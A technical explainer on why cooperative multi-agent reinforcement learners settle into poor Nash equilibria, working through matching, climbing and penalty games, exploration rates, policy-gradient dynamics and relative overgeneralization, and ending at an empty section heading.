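# Premature convergence to poor Nash equilibria in cooperative multi-agent learning

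## Common-reward games, their equilibria, and how agents learn in them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a single shared reward. The agents may be simulated robot hands, units in the video game StarCraft or players in a football simulator. Such a team can settle into a Nash equilibrium, a joint behaviour that no agent can improve on by changing its own actions alone. If the team could do better by changing together, the equilibrium is a poor one, and researchers call settling there premature convergence. The usual diagnosis is too little exploration, meaning that the agents stopped trying new actions too early. Exploration may also contribute to the problem, because an agent that keeps trying new actions is an unreliable partner, which can make the best joint action look too risky to its teammates. More randomness may therefore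 reduce one cause of premature convergence while making the other worse.

The smallest example has two agents with two actions each, a and b. They choose at the same time, and both receive the reward in the resulting cell of the payoff table.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 2 (optimal equilibrium) | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 1 (poor equilibrium) |

Suppose both agents have settled on b and receive a reward of 1 every round. If either agent alone switches to a, the reward drops to 0. Neither has a reason to switch alone, so (b,b) is a Nash equilibrium, even though both would receive 2 if they switched together. The two agents always receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

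### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from game theory, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches them with reinforcement learning terms. A joint action is one action from each agent, taken at the same time. A common-reward game gives every agent the same reward for each joint action. A policy assigns a probability to each of an agent's actions, and a deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one of them. A joint policy covers all the agents. It is a product policy if each agent draws its action independently of the others, as when every agent runs its own random number generator. Drawing actions independently can lower the average reward. In the two-action game, a shared coin could send both agents to a on heads and to b on tails, for an average reward of 1.5, while two agents who each toss their own coin mismatch half the time and average 0.75.

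An agent's best response is any policy that maximizes its expected reward when every other agent's policy is fixed. At least one best response is always deterministic, because expected reward is linear in the agent's own probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others. The optimal equilibrium is the one with the highest shared reward (much of the literature calls it Pareto-optimal), and any equilibrium with a lower reward is a poor one. Every finite common-reward game has an optimal equilibrium, because no agent can gain by deviating from the joint action with the highest reward in the table.

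Agents can also choose their actions at random in an equilibrium. If agent 2 plays a with probability q, agent 1's expected reward is 2q for a and 1 − q for b, and the two are equal at q = 1/3. When both agents play a with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, and their average reward is 2/3, which is lower than at (a,a) or (b,b). If both agents start with a probability of playing a above 1/3, and each shifts towards whichever action currently has the higher expected reward, they end at (a,a); if both start below 1/3, they end at (b,b). An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which a learning rule ends at that equilibrium.

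A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium, while a risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for an agent unsure of its partner. The two can differ, as in the stag hunt. Two hunters who take a stag together get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because 4 is more than 3. Risk dominance depends on what each hunter would lose by deviating alone. The product of these losses is (4 − 3)² = 1 for stag and (3 − 1)² = 4 for hare, and the larger product makes hare risk-dominant.

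The stag hunt is not a common-reward game, though. With two agents, two actions and one shared reward, the better-paid equilibrium is also the safer one. Both equilibria have the same two mismatch cells next to them, so agents lose more by deviating from the better-paid one. Safety and reward can conflict only when there is a third action. An agent may then prefer an action that does tolerably well against everything its partner might do over its own part of the best joint action, which researchers call relative overgeneralization.

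### Three test games

*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a matching game with three actions, in which every match is an equilibrium and every mismatch carries a penalty of 20.

| Matching game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 (poor) | −20 | −20 |
| **B** | −20 | 10 (poor) | −20 |
| **C** | −20 | −20 | 20 (optimal) |

Two older games come from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). In the climbing game, agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 chooses the column.

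| Climbing game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 (optimal) | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 (poor) | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The game has only these two deterministic equilibria. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on overestimated action values, also counts (C,C), the cell worth 5, as a local optimum, but that cell is not a Nash equilibrium because agent 2 can switch to B and raise the reward to 6. Agent 1 can then switch to B as well and raise it to 7. The game is named for this climb, which ends at the worse of the two equilibria.

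| Penalty game (k ≤ 0) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 (optimal) | 0 | k |
| **B** | 0 | 2 (poor) | 0 |
| **C** | k | 0 | 10 (optimal) |

This game is difficult because it has two optimal equilibria, so each agent can play its half of an optimal joint action and the pair can still receive k. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) varies k from 0 down to −100 to make the game harder. That paper lists one agent's actions in reverse order, as *QSIM* does for the climbing game, so the 11 is in the bottom left corner of their tables, but the game is the same.

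### Games with many states

Tasks that last longer than one move can be modelled as games with many states. In each state, the agents' joint action determines the shared reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy gives the probabilities of its actions in each state. Agents maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. This standard objective has no term that rewards randomness. A Nash equilibrium is defined as before, except that a deviating agent can now change its policy in any number of states.

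The small payoff tables above remain useful because each state has a table of the same kind. Its entry for each joint action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Unlike the entries in the earlier tables, these change as the agents' later behaviour changes.

If a single controller chose joint actions, the problem would reduce to ordinary single-agent learning, and some deterministic joint policy would be optimal. Garrido-Merchán warns that people read too much into this reduction. It preserves the best attainable value but doesn't show that separate agents, each choosing its own part of the joint action, will reach it. In many tasks, each agent also sees only part of the state through its own observations, which makes agreement even harder.

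### How agents learn

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of what each action is worth. After playing action a and receiving reward r, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards r: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 1 drops to 0.9 after a reward of 0. With many states, the agent keeps an estimate for each state and action, and replaces r in the update with the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For a single agent in an unchanging environment, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent samples every action infinitely often and α shrinks at the right pace. The values of α must sum to infinity so that the updates can overcome a bad start, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains,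 and their squares must have a finite sum so that the estimates settle.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of the policy, typically the weights of a neural network. The agent plays for a while, then shifts the parameters so that actions that did better than its average become more probable and the others less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the step for a single agent among several as the average of ∇ log π(action | observation) × advantage, where π is the policy and the advantage is how much better the action did than the policy's average. An action that the agent almost never samples contributes almost nothing to this average, so its probability barely changes, however good the action is.

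Actor-critic methods combine policy gradients with value learning. The actor is a policy trained by gradient steps, and the critic is a value function trained on the same experience and used to compute the advantage. Much of the difference between multi-agent methods is in what information the critic receives.

The simplest way to train several agents at once is to have each one ignore that the others are learning. Such an independent learner estimates values only for its own actions and does not observe its partners' actions. This is sound if the partners' policies stay fixed, because the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose solution is a best response to those policies. During training, however, the partners' policies change, so the rewards for a given action change too, a problem known as non-stationarity.

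A joint-action learner observes its partners' actions. It estimates a value for every joint action, counts how often each partner has played each action, and scores its own actions by averaging the joint values over those frequencies. Claus and Boutilier point out that this extra information need not help much, because the agent still bases its choice on an average over its partners' behaviour, which is roughly the value an independent learner would have reached.

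Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common arrangement today. During training, agents may use the full state and one another's actions, but once deployed, each acts only on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places it between fully decentralised learning and full central control, which scales badly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (five agents with ten actions each have 100,000). *The Hitchhiker's Guide* holds that a centralised critic resolves non-stationarity during training. Garrido-Merchán disagrees, arguing that the critic's target is fixed only while the joint policy is fixed, and the joint policy keeps changing. He seems to be right. Even in a one-state game, where the payoff table never changes and a critic that sees joint actions can learn all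 of it, each actor still evaluates its actions against what its partners currently do. The critic can correctly value (C,C) at 20 in the matching game while both actors have good reason to avoid C.

Three algorithms of this family, MAPPO, HAPPO and QMIX, recur in the experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names QMIX and MAPPO among its standard examples. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains each agent's policy by policy-gradient steps of limited size, with a critic that sees the global state. HAPPO, its heterogeneous-agent relative, updates the agents one after another. Liu and colleagues note that it has been proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium, which need not be the optimal one. QMIX learns a value function for each agent and combines these into a team value that never falls when an agent's own value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action,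 and together these actions maximise the estimated team value.

### Exploration, and why one agent's is not enough

An agent that always plays the action it currently rates highest never learns about the others. Under epsilon-greedy exploration it plays its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws uniformly from all its actions. Boltzmann exploration lets the estimates decide how often to stray: the probability of action a is exp(Q(a)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The temperature T sets the weight of randomness against reward. Take an agent at (b,b) in the two-action game that rates a at 0 and b at 1. At T = 1 it tries a 27% of the time. At T = 0.1 it tries a about once in 22,000 steps, and two such agents try it together about once in 485 million. (A joint policy in which every agent's Boltzmann probabilities match its true expected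 values against the others is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE.)

Epsilon-greedy agents face the same obstacle, and its size is easier to calculate. With three actions and ε = 0.1, an agent plays a given non-preferred action with probability 0.1/3, or once in 30 steps on average. Two agents explore independently, so they try that action together once in 30² = 900 steps. Five agents do so once in 30⁵ steps, or about 24 million. In general, the average wait is (m/ε)ⁿ steps for n agents with m actions each.

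| Exploration rate ε | Two agents, three actions | Five agents, three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 steps | 2.4 trillion steps |
| 10% | 900 steps | 24.3 million steps |
| 50% | 36 steps | 7,776 steps |
| 100% | 9 steps | 243 steps |

The exact figures depend on how exploration is defined. Claus and Boutilier exclude the preferred action from exploratory steps, which shortens the waits at 10% exploration to 400 and 3.2 million steps. The waits can be far longer in a game with many states. If the better equilibrium requires two agents to deviate together on three steps in a row, the wait of 900 becomes 900³, or 729 million.

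Successful coordination is rare, and failed attempts also teach the agents to avoid the better action. If two independent Q-learners are playing (A,A) in the matching game, earning 5, with ε = 0.1, then when one tries C, the other also plays C only once in 30 times on average. The average reward for C is (20 − 29 × 20)/30, or about −18.7, while A averages 3.3 even with the partner's exploration. The agent has explored C repeatedly and correctly concluded that C is bad given what its partner does. A single reward of 20 will not raise its estimate for C above that for A unless the learning rate is above roughly 0.57. More exploration eventually makes C's average reward higher than A's, but only once ε passes 5/6, when the agents are playing almost at random.

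Reducing exploration over time, as is standard practice, makes joint discovery even rarer. Suppose two agents have three actions each and set ε to 1/t at step t. Each agent still tries every action infinitely often, as Q-learning requires, because 1/t sums to infinity. But as long as neither agent's preferred action changes, the chance that both try a particular alternative at step t is 1/(9t²), so the expected number of these joint trials over an infinitely long run is about 0.18.

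## Analysis of learning from shared reward alone

Long waits for a joint deviation are a sampling problem. An agent that knew the exact expected reward of each of its actions would not have to wait, but it could still end up in the poor equilibrium. This can happen because separate agents, although they can reach every deterministic joint action, pass through mismatched actions when moving from one joint action to another.

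### One joint distribution or two separate policies

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, show this with the two-action game in which the reward is 2 for (a,a), 1 for (b,b) and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose first that a central learner picks the joint action. It chooses a probability x for each of the four cells, so its expected reward, J = 2x(a,a) + x(b,b), is linear in those probabilities. From any starting distribution, the learner can move in a straight line towards always playing (a,a). The expected reward changes at a constant rate along that line and is highest at the end, so it rises from the first step and there is no poor local maximum. For example, a central learner at (b,b) that shifts a probability ε to (a,a) raises its expected reward from 1 to 1 + ε.

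Two separate agents cannot make that shift. If agent 1 plays a with probability p and agent 2 plays it with probability q, their expected reward is

J(p,q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

If both agents start at (b,b) and raise their probability of playing a to ε, their expected reward becomes 1 − 2ε + 3ε², because they mismatch about 2ε of the time and meet at (a,a) only ε² of the time. The expected reward falls to 0.83 at ε = 0.1 and does not return to 1 until ε reaches 2/3.

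The gradient of J has components 3q − 1 for agent 1 and 3p − 1 for agent 2, so each agent's direction of movement depends only on its partner. Both components are zero at the mixed equilibrium (1/3, 1/3), where the reward is 2/3. With u = p − 1/3 and v = q − 1/3, the reward is J = 2/3 + 3uv. It rises if both agents move away from the mixed equilibrium in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions, so this point is a saddle.

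The same substitution gives the basin of attraction of the poor corner. Under gradient ascent with small steps, u changes at the rate 3v and v at the rate 3u. The sum u + v therefore grows in proportion to itself, and the difference u − v dies away. If p + q starts below 2/3, the sum is negative and becomes more so until one agent's probability of a reaches 0. Projected gradient ascent clips probabilities to the range from 0 to 1, so that agent stays at 0, and its partner, whose gradient is now −1, follows it down. Starts with p + q above 2/3 end at (a,a) by the mirror image of this argument. The poor basin is thus a triangle with two sides of length 2/3 and an area of 2/9, or 22% of all starting policies. (Zhang and colleagues need only the smaller square in which both probabilities are below 1/3, which is half of it.)

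Every continuous path from (b,b) to (a,a) crosses the line p + q = 2/3, where v = −u and the reward is 2/3 − 3u². The reward on this line is at most 2/3, so any such path lowers the team's reward by at least a third.

This game has no penalties, and adding them widens the valley. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the three matching cells have rewards of 10, 5 and 1, and every mismatch has a reward of −30. If two agents at the 5 both shift a probability ε towards the 10, their expected reward is 5 − 70ε + 75ε², which stays below 5 until ε passes 14/15. Ye and colleagues also prove that there are tasks in which multi-agent policy gradient, with a small enough learning rate, converges to a suboptimal policy from a region of starting parameters with positive volume, not just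 from isolated points. They prove that there are also tasks in which QMIX's family of methods converges to a suboptimal policy from some set of starts, even with a function class rich enough to remove QMIX's own limits on what it can represent. The single-agent counterparts, softmax policy gradient and tabular Q-learning, both reach the optimum.

The optimal equilibrium is a pair of separate policies, so keeping the agents separate doesn't rule it out, but does make it harder to reach during training. Ye and colleagues therefore train the agents as if they chose in turn, each knowing the choices already made, and then copy the result into separate policies. In the two-action game, the second agent learns to match the first, so a is worth 2 to the first agent and b is worth 1, which removes the valley. They prove that, when every agent observes the full state, this procedure has the same optimality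 guarantee as the single-agent algorithm used for training.

Learning can also converge to poor corners in games with many states. In another example by Zhang and colleagues, each of two agents moves between three states. In the home state, action b earns 1 and nearly always keeps the agent there, while action a earns nothing and nearly always sends it to a waiting state. If both agents are in the waiting state together, each has a 90% chance of moving to a state that pays 10. The team averages about 6.18 per step if both always choose a and about 1.87 if both always choose b. Yet when both always choose b, raising either agent's probability of a lowers the average, at a rate of about 4.69 per unit of probability. An agent that leaves home alone loses its safe reward immediately, while the benefit requires both agents to leave and is therefore proportional to the product of two small probabilities.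 Zhang and colleagues prove that policy gradient then drives both probabilities to zero.

### How the standard objective removes exploration

Mismatches lead agents towards the poor equilibrium, and the standard objective gives them a reason to stop trying anything else once they are near it. With the partners' policies fixed, expected reward is linear in the agent's own action probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always a best response and, unless actions tie, any remaining randomness lowers expected reward. An agent at (A,A) in the matching game that tries C once in a hundred rounds loses 25 each time, or 0.25 per round on average. The objective does not reward it for what it might learn from the trial. Liu and colleagues attribute premature convergence to this feature, arguing that maximising the standard objective leads agents to exploit whatever local optimum they have found.

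Gradient steps remove the randomness gradually. Most deep-learning methods use a softmax policy for discrete actions, in which the agent keeps a number θ(a), called a logit, for each action and plays a with probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). In a one-state game, the derivative of expected reward with respect to θ(a) is

π(a) × (Q(a) − V),

where π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is its average value against the partners' current policies and V is the policy's average reward. The bracket is the action's advantage, and the factor π(a) keeps the update for a rare action small.

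This effect greatly slows recovery. In the two-action game, p changes at the rate 2p²(1 − p)²(3q − 1) under a softmax policy. If agent 2 has switched permanently to a, agent 1 gains by following, but it takes about 76 times as long to reach p = 1/2 from 0.001 as from 0.1.

Slow recovery also makes the poor basin larger. From p = 0.03 and q = 0.9, projected ascent leads to (a,a) because p + q is above 2/3. With softmax policies, agent 2 initially abandons a about five times faster than agent 1 takes it up, and the pair ends at (b,b). Integrating the two equations gives a poor basin of about 30% of the square, up from 22% under projected ascent. Letting an action become rare too early accounts for the extra eight points, while the other 22 do not depend on shrinking updates.

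### The matching game, worked through

Liu and colleagues calculate exactly how MAPPO and HAPPO behave in the matching game, where matching on A, B or C earns a reward of 5, 10 or 20 respectively and a mismatch earns a reward of −20. Both agents start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of choosing A, B and C, so they initially match 44% of the time and receive an average reward of −8.2.

An agent's average reward from each action in this game depends only on how often its partner plays A, B and C. If the partner plays them with probabilities x, y and z, the average reward is 25x − 20 for A, 30y − 20 for B and 40z − 20 for C.

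| Partner's probabilities of A, B, C | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −5 | −14 | −12 | A |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.5 | −18.5 | −18 | A |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −11.7 | −10 | −6.7 | C |
| 8/13, 0, 5/13 | −4.6 | −20 | −4.6 | A and C tie |

MAPPO updates both agents at once, each against the other's old policy. Subtracting the average reward of −8.2 gives advantages of 3.2 for A, −5.8 for B and −3.8 for C, so both agents move towards A. As they play A more often, its lead over C grows, from 7 at first to 20.5 when each agent plays A 90% of the time. The agents converge on (A,A), which pays 5, rather than (C,C), which pays 20.

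HAPPO's sequential updates might seem to help, because the second agent can respond to what the first has just done. Here they reinforce the mistake. Agent 1 faces the same advantages as under MAPPO and raises its probability of A above 0.6. Agent 2 then evaluates its actions against a partner who plays A more often than before, and finds A better than agent 1 did. (Liu and colleagues leave out the clipping that limits the size of each step in both methods, since it does not change where the agents end up.)

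This calculation has no sampling error, so more data would not change the agents' choices. Each agent's partner plays C too rarely, which is a different problem from the "insufficient exploration" that Liu and colleagues diagnose.

How often the partner must play C before C becomes the better response depends on what else the partner plays. If the partner mixes only A and C, the probability of C must exceed 5/13, or about 38%. A larger reward lowers this threshold, but even if the reward for (C,C) were 1,000 instead of 20, the threshold would still be 2.4%. The starting policies therefore determine the result. From uniform policies, C is already the best response, and exact updates lead to (C,C). Liu and colleagues chose their starting policies to imitate agents whose early learning has taken them towards a reasonably good local optimum. This is plausible, but they assume the drift towards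 A instead of deriving it, and exact learning from uniform policies would not produce it in this game. In the climbing game, by contrast, the optimal action has a lower average reward than a safe one even when the partner plays uniformly at random. The calculation shows that MAPPO and HAPPO cannot recover from a bad start in Liu and colleagues' game, but it does not indicate how often they would get into one.

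### What the convergence theorems guarantee

HAPPO comes with a proof of convergence, but it can still end at a reward of 5 when 20 is available because the theorem addresses a different failure. In that failure, updates that would each raise the reward on their own lower it when made together. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba et al., 2023) illustrates this with a game that pays 2 if exactly one of two agents plays action 1, 0 if neither does and −1 if both do. If each agent plays action 0 more than 60% of the time, action 1 is the best response for both. When they update simultaneously, both switch to action 1 and receive −1, the worst reward in the game. If they update in turn, agent 1 switches to action 1 and agent 2 responds with action 0, for a reward of 2.

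Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into HAPPO and its sibling HATRPO. Their starting point is an identity: the advantage of a joint action equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first agent's action, and so on down the line. From it they derive a lower bound on the return of a new joint policy:

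J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ [L − C × D], with one term for each agent.

L is the expected advantage of the agent's new policy given the updates made by the agents before it. D measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and C is a constant. An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its old policy, so if each agent in turn maximises its term, no term is negative and the return cannot fall.

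*Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba and Feng, 2022) extends the argument to a template that covers HATRPO, HAPPO and other algorithms. Each agent in turn maximises its expected advantage, less a penalty for moving away from its old policy. No algorithm of this form lowers the joint return, and all of them converge to a Nash equilibrium. Zhong and colleagues restate the result under the assumption that every agent observes the full state. The practical algorithms approximate these idealised updates with neural networks and sampled data.

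Both the guarantee and the definition of a Nash equilibrium concern changes by one agent at a time. At (A,A) in the matching game, either agent can only lose by changing its action alone, so the updates stop and the theorem holds. Steady improvement may even be a handicap, because every path out of the poor corner in the two-action game passes through lower rewards. An algorithm that moves in small steps and never lets the return fall cannot leave that corner. The 2021 proofs assume that every action keeps some minimum probability, but that minimum can be too small to preserve useful exploration, since in the matching game C is worth playing only if the partner plays it a substantial part of the time.

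Theorems about Markov potential games have the same limitation. In these multi-state games, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. A common-reward game is the simplest case, with the shared return as the potential. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs of "global convergence" for softmax policy gradient in a class of these games. But the two-action game is a potential game, and policy gradient reaches its poor corner from about 30% of starting policies. "Global" can therefore refer only to where the agents may start, and does not guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium.

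For their own algorithm, Zhang and colleagues guarantee less than a Nash equilibrium. They study networks in which each agent acts on its own local state and learns from the states and actions of agents up to k links away. They prove that the gradient of the average reward becomes small as training continues, up to two errors that more training does not remove. One comes from ignoring agents more than k links away and shrinks geometrically as k grows. The other comes from the limits of the function that approximates action values. A small gradient shows that the agents are near a stationary point, where small changes in the policy parameters have almost no first-order effect. (With a sufficiently strong entropy bonus they do prove convergence to a global optimum, though of the objective that includes the bonus.)

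A stationary point need not be an equilibrium when agents cannot observe the full state. In one example, a single agent makes decisions and a hidden state is L, M or R, with a reward of 1 in L and R and 0 in M. The agent chooses between left and right without observing the state. Left keeps L where it is, moves M to L and moves R to M, and right does the reverse. If the agent chooses left half the time, the system spends a third of its time in each state and the average reward is 2/3. The gradient there is zero, because choosing left more often helps in L by as much as it hurts in R, and the agent cannot tell the two states apart. But choosing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13, or about 0.77, so this stationary point is not an equilibrium.

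This example shows that a stationary point need not be an equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that learning gets stuck at such points. Choosing left half the time gives the lowest average reward of any random policy here, since the reward rises towards 1 as the agent commits to either direction. Sampling noise would soon push a real learner off the point, and the gradient would then carry it further away. The poor corner of the two-action game is a more serious problem because learning pulls agents back to it.

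### Which basin a policy gradient enters

If every deterministic equilibrium has its own basin, the practical question is how likely learning is to enter the right one. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. They build on a theorem by Giannou and colleagues (2022) that policy gradient converges to a sufficiently stable Nash equilibrium if it starts close enough and the step sizes shrink at the right pace. The theorem applies equally to good and bad equilibria, so Shcherbinin and colleagues measure the probability that the policies are inside the region of a chosen equilibrium after a fixed number of steps.

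In the stag hunt, plain policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the initial policies in a 21 × 21 grid. Meta-MAPG, an algorithm in which each agent also accounts for how its present behaviour will change what everyone learns next, reached it from 42.6%.

Meta-MAPG adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient, one for the effect of an agent's policy on its own later learning and one for the effect on its partner's. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each correction separately on 100 matched random seeds. Agents cooperated in 27% of runs with the own-learning correction alone, the same as with plain policy gradient, and in 42% with the partner correction alone, the same as with both. The gain did not come from larger steps, because raising the learning rate of plain policy gradient to match the step size left cooperation at 27.2%. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma,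 the partner correction alone raised the success rate from 8% to 32%.

The two-action game helps explain this. An ordinary gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed, so near the poor corner it reflects only the reward lost to a mismatch. An agent that anticipates its partner's learning can also take into account the benefit of drawing the partner towards the better action. But this correction for the partner's learning does not generally vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on shifts the point at which learning settles. Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend fading it out once the agents are in the right basin. In the stag hunt this made no measurable difference, with 42.5% cooperation when they faded it out and 41.25% when they left it on.

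Their percentages do not apply to common-reward games. Agents in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma have individual rewards, and hunting hare is the safer choice, which helps explain why plain policy gradient agents cooperate so rarely. In the two-action common-reward game, the better equilibrium is also the safer one, and its basin covers 70% to 78% of starting policies, depending on the policy parametrisation.

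The test closest to a shared task used neural networks in the cooking game Overcooked, on a layout where neither of two cooks can make soup alone. The agents split the reward for each delivered soup equally and also earned individual rewards for intermediate steps. Over 25 seeds, the median final return was zero for every method. The partner correction had the highest mean, 4.77 against 3.10 for the unmodified baseline, but a single run that scored 117 accounts for almost all of that mean. The baseline agents found some way to cooperate in more runs. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the signal fragile, and it gives little reason yet to expect that anticipating a partner's learning would help larger teams escape poor equilibria.

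## Analysis of learning beside partners who explore

Agents that start from uniform policies and know exact action values reach the optimal equilibrium in the matching game but move away from it in the climbing game. An agent can correctly estimate the average reward of each of its actions and still abandon its part of the best joint action, because the average for that action includes the rounds in which its partner was trying other actions.

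### The climbing and penalty games beside a random partner

In the climbing game, (A,A) pays 11, (B,B) pays 7, and a mismatch of A with B costs 30. When both agents choose uniformly at random, their actions have these average rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| **Agent 2** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

C is the best action for both agents, so both move towards it and reach (C,C), where the reward is 5. They then make the climb that gives the game its name, passing through a joint action with a reward of 6 to the poor equilibrium (B,B). Too little exploration cannot explain this result, because at the start the agents play (A,A) as often as any other joint action.

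The outcome changes if one agent keeps its action fixed. When agent 1 always plays A, agent 2 earns 11 from A, −30 from B and 0 from C, so it learns to play A. If the agents take turns finding their best response while the other's action stays fixed, they reach (A,A) whenever the first agent to stay fixed is playing A, which is a third of the time if its action is random. The penalty of 30 therefore keeps the agents from the optimum in combination with a partner whose actions vary, not by itself.

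How often the partner must play A before A is agent 1's best response depends on what else the partner plays. If it plays A with probability p and B otherwise, agent 1's average reward is 41p − 30 for A, 7 − 37p for B and 6 − 6p for C, so A is the best response only when p exceeds 36/47, or about 77%. If the partner mixes A with C instead, the threshold is about 31%. A larger reward for (A,A) would also help, but against a partner that plays all three actions equally often, it would have to rise from 11 to more than 41 before agent 1 preferred A to C.

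In the penalty game, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 against a uniform partner, and the safe action B averages 2/3, so B is better when k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30, and A can do worse than B even against a partner who usually plays A. If that partner plays C more than one time in eleven and A the rest of the time, A has a negative average, while B averages 0.

### Relative overgeneralization, shadowed equilibria and alter-exploration

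In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) borrow the term relative overgeneralization from Wiegand's 2004 work on evolutionary algorithms to describe agents preferring a poor equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary partners. Wiegand showed that this preference can persist even when agents' choices of action are highly random.

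This can happen without penalties. Wei and Luke give a game with payoff rows (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). The optimal equilibrium yields 10, but against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the three actions average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33. The third action has the highest average because it yields 6 and 7 in two of the three columns.

Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (2007), trace the problem to what an independent learner stores. Because the learner has no separate values for joint actions, its value for one of its own actions is an average:

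Q(own action) = Σ P(joint action | own action) × Q(joint action).

The probabilities in this sum come from the partners' exploration. Fulda and Ventura say that an individual action shadows a joint action if the agent rates the individual action highest but every joint action containing it is worth less than the shadowed one. They call the shadowing maximal when the shadowed joint action is the best in the game. In the climbing game, C maximally shadows (A,A) for a learner with a random partner, since no joint action containing C has a reward above 6.

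They also prove that cooperating Q-learners behave optimally if three conditions hold: each agent has learned its individually best policy, no agent experiences maximal shadowing, and only one joint action is optimal. The climbing game has a single optimum, so it fails only the shadowing condition. The penalty game has two optima, so it fails the uniqueness condition as well.

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) uses a related definition that does not involve averages. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if one agent's deviation from the equilibrium can produce a lower reward than any single agent's deviation from that joint policy. In the climbing game, a single agent's deviation from (A,A) or (B,B) can produce a reward of −30, while no such deviation from (C,C) produces less than 0. (C,C) therefore shadows both equilibria.

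Shadowing and relative overgeneralization often coincide, but neither implies the other. In the penalty game with k = −4, (B,B) shadows both optimal equilibria, but against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, A and C average 2 and B averages only 0.67. In Wei and Luke's game, the worst single deviation from either equilibrium yields 0, so the poor equilibrium does not shadow the optimal one, but the averages favour the poor one. The averages better predict what agents will learn, because agents act on them.

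Matignon and colleagues give the name alter-exploration to a further difficulty. When one agent explores, its partners' rewards change, and they may adapt as if the agent had changed its policy. Their adaptation then disturbs the first agent in turn. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Matignon and colleagues call the global exploration. An individual learner has to cope with the n − 1 others. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities are:

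| Agents | At least one agent explores | At least one of a given agent's partners explores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

Reducing each agent's exploration makes partners steadier but joint discovery rarer. For five agents to keep global exploration at 10%, each may explore only 2.1% of the time. With three actions each, they then take about 62 billion steps on average to all try a particular alternative together, up from 24 million when each explores 10% of the time.

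Even modest exploration can change which actions agents settle on. Suppose both agents in the climbing game explore epsilon-greedily at a constant rate, and each prefers the action with the highest exact average payoff against the other. From (C,C), they reach (B,B) only if ε is below 3/37, or about 8%. Between 8% and 12%, agent 2 switches to B but agent 1 stays at C, because agent 2 still occasionally plays A, which pulls agent 1's average payoff for B below that for C. Above 12%, neither leaves C. At the common setting of 10%, the agents therefore settle on a pair of preferred actions that pays 6 and is not an equilibrium of the game.

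The optimal equilibrium is more stable once the agents have found it, since by the same calculation both continue to prefer A until ε exceeds 0.52. That calculation uses average rewards, and a learner that updates from single rewards is less stable. At ε = 0.1, agent 1's average reward is 9.3 for A and 0.4 for C, but one reward of −30 pushes its estimate for A below that for C if the learning rate is above about 0.23. Matignon and colleagues warn that exploration can destroy an optimal policy in this way.

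### Changing the average and leaving the exploration alone

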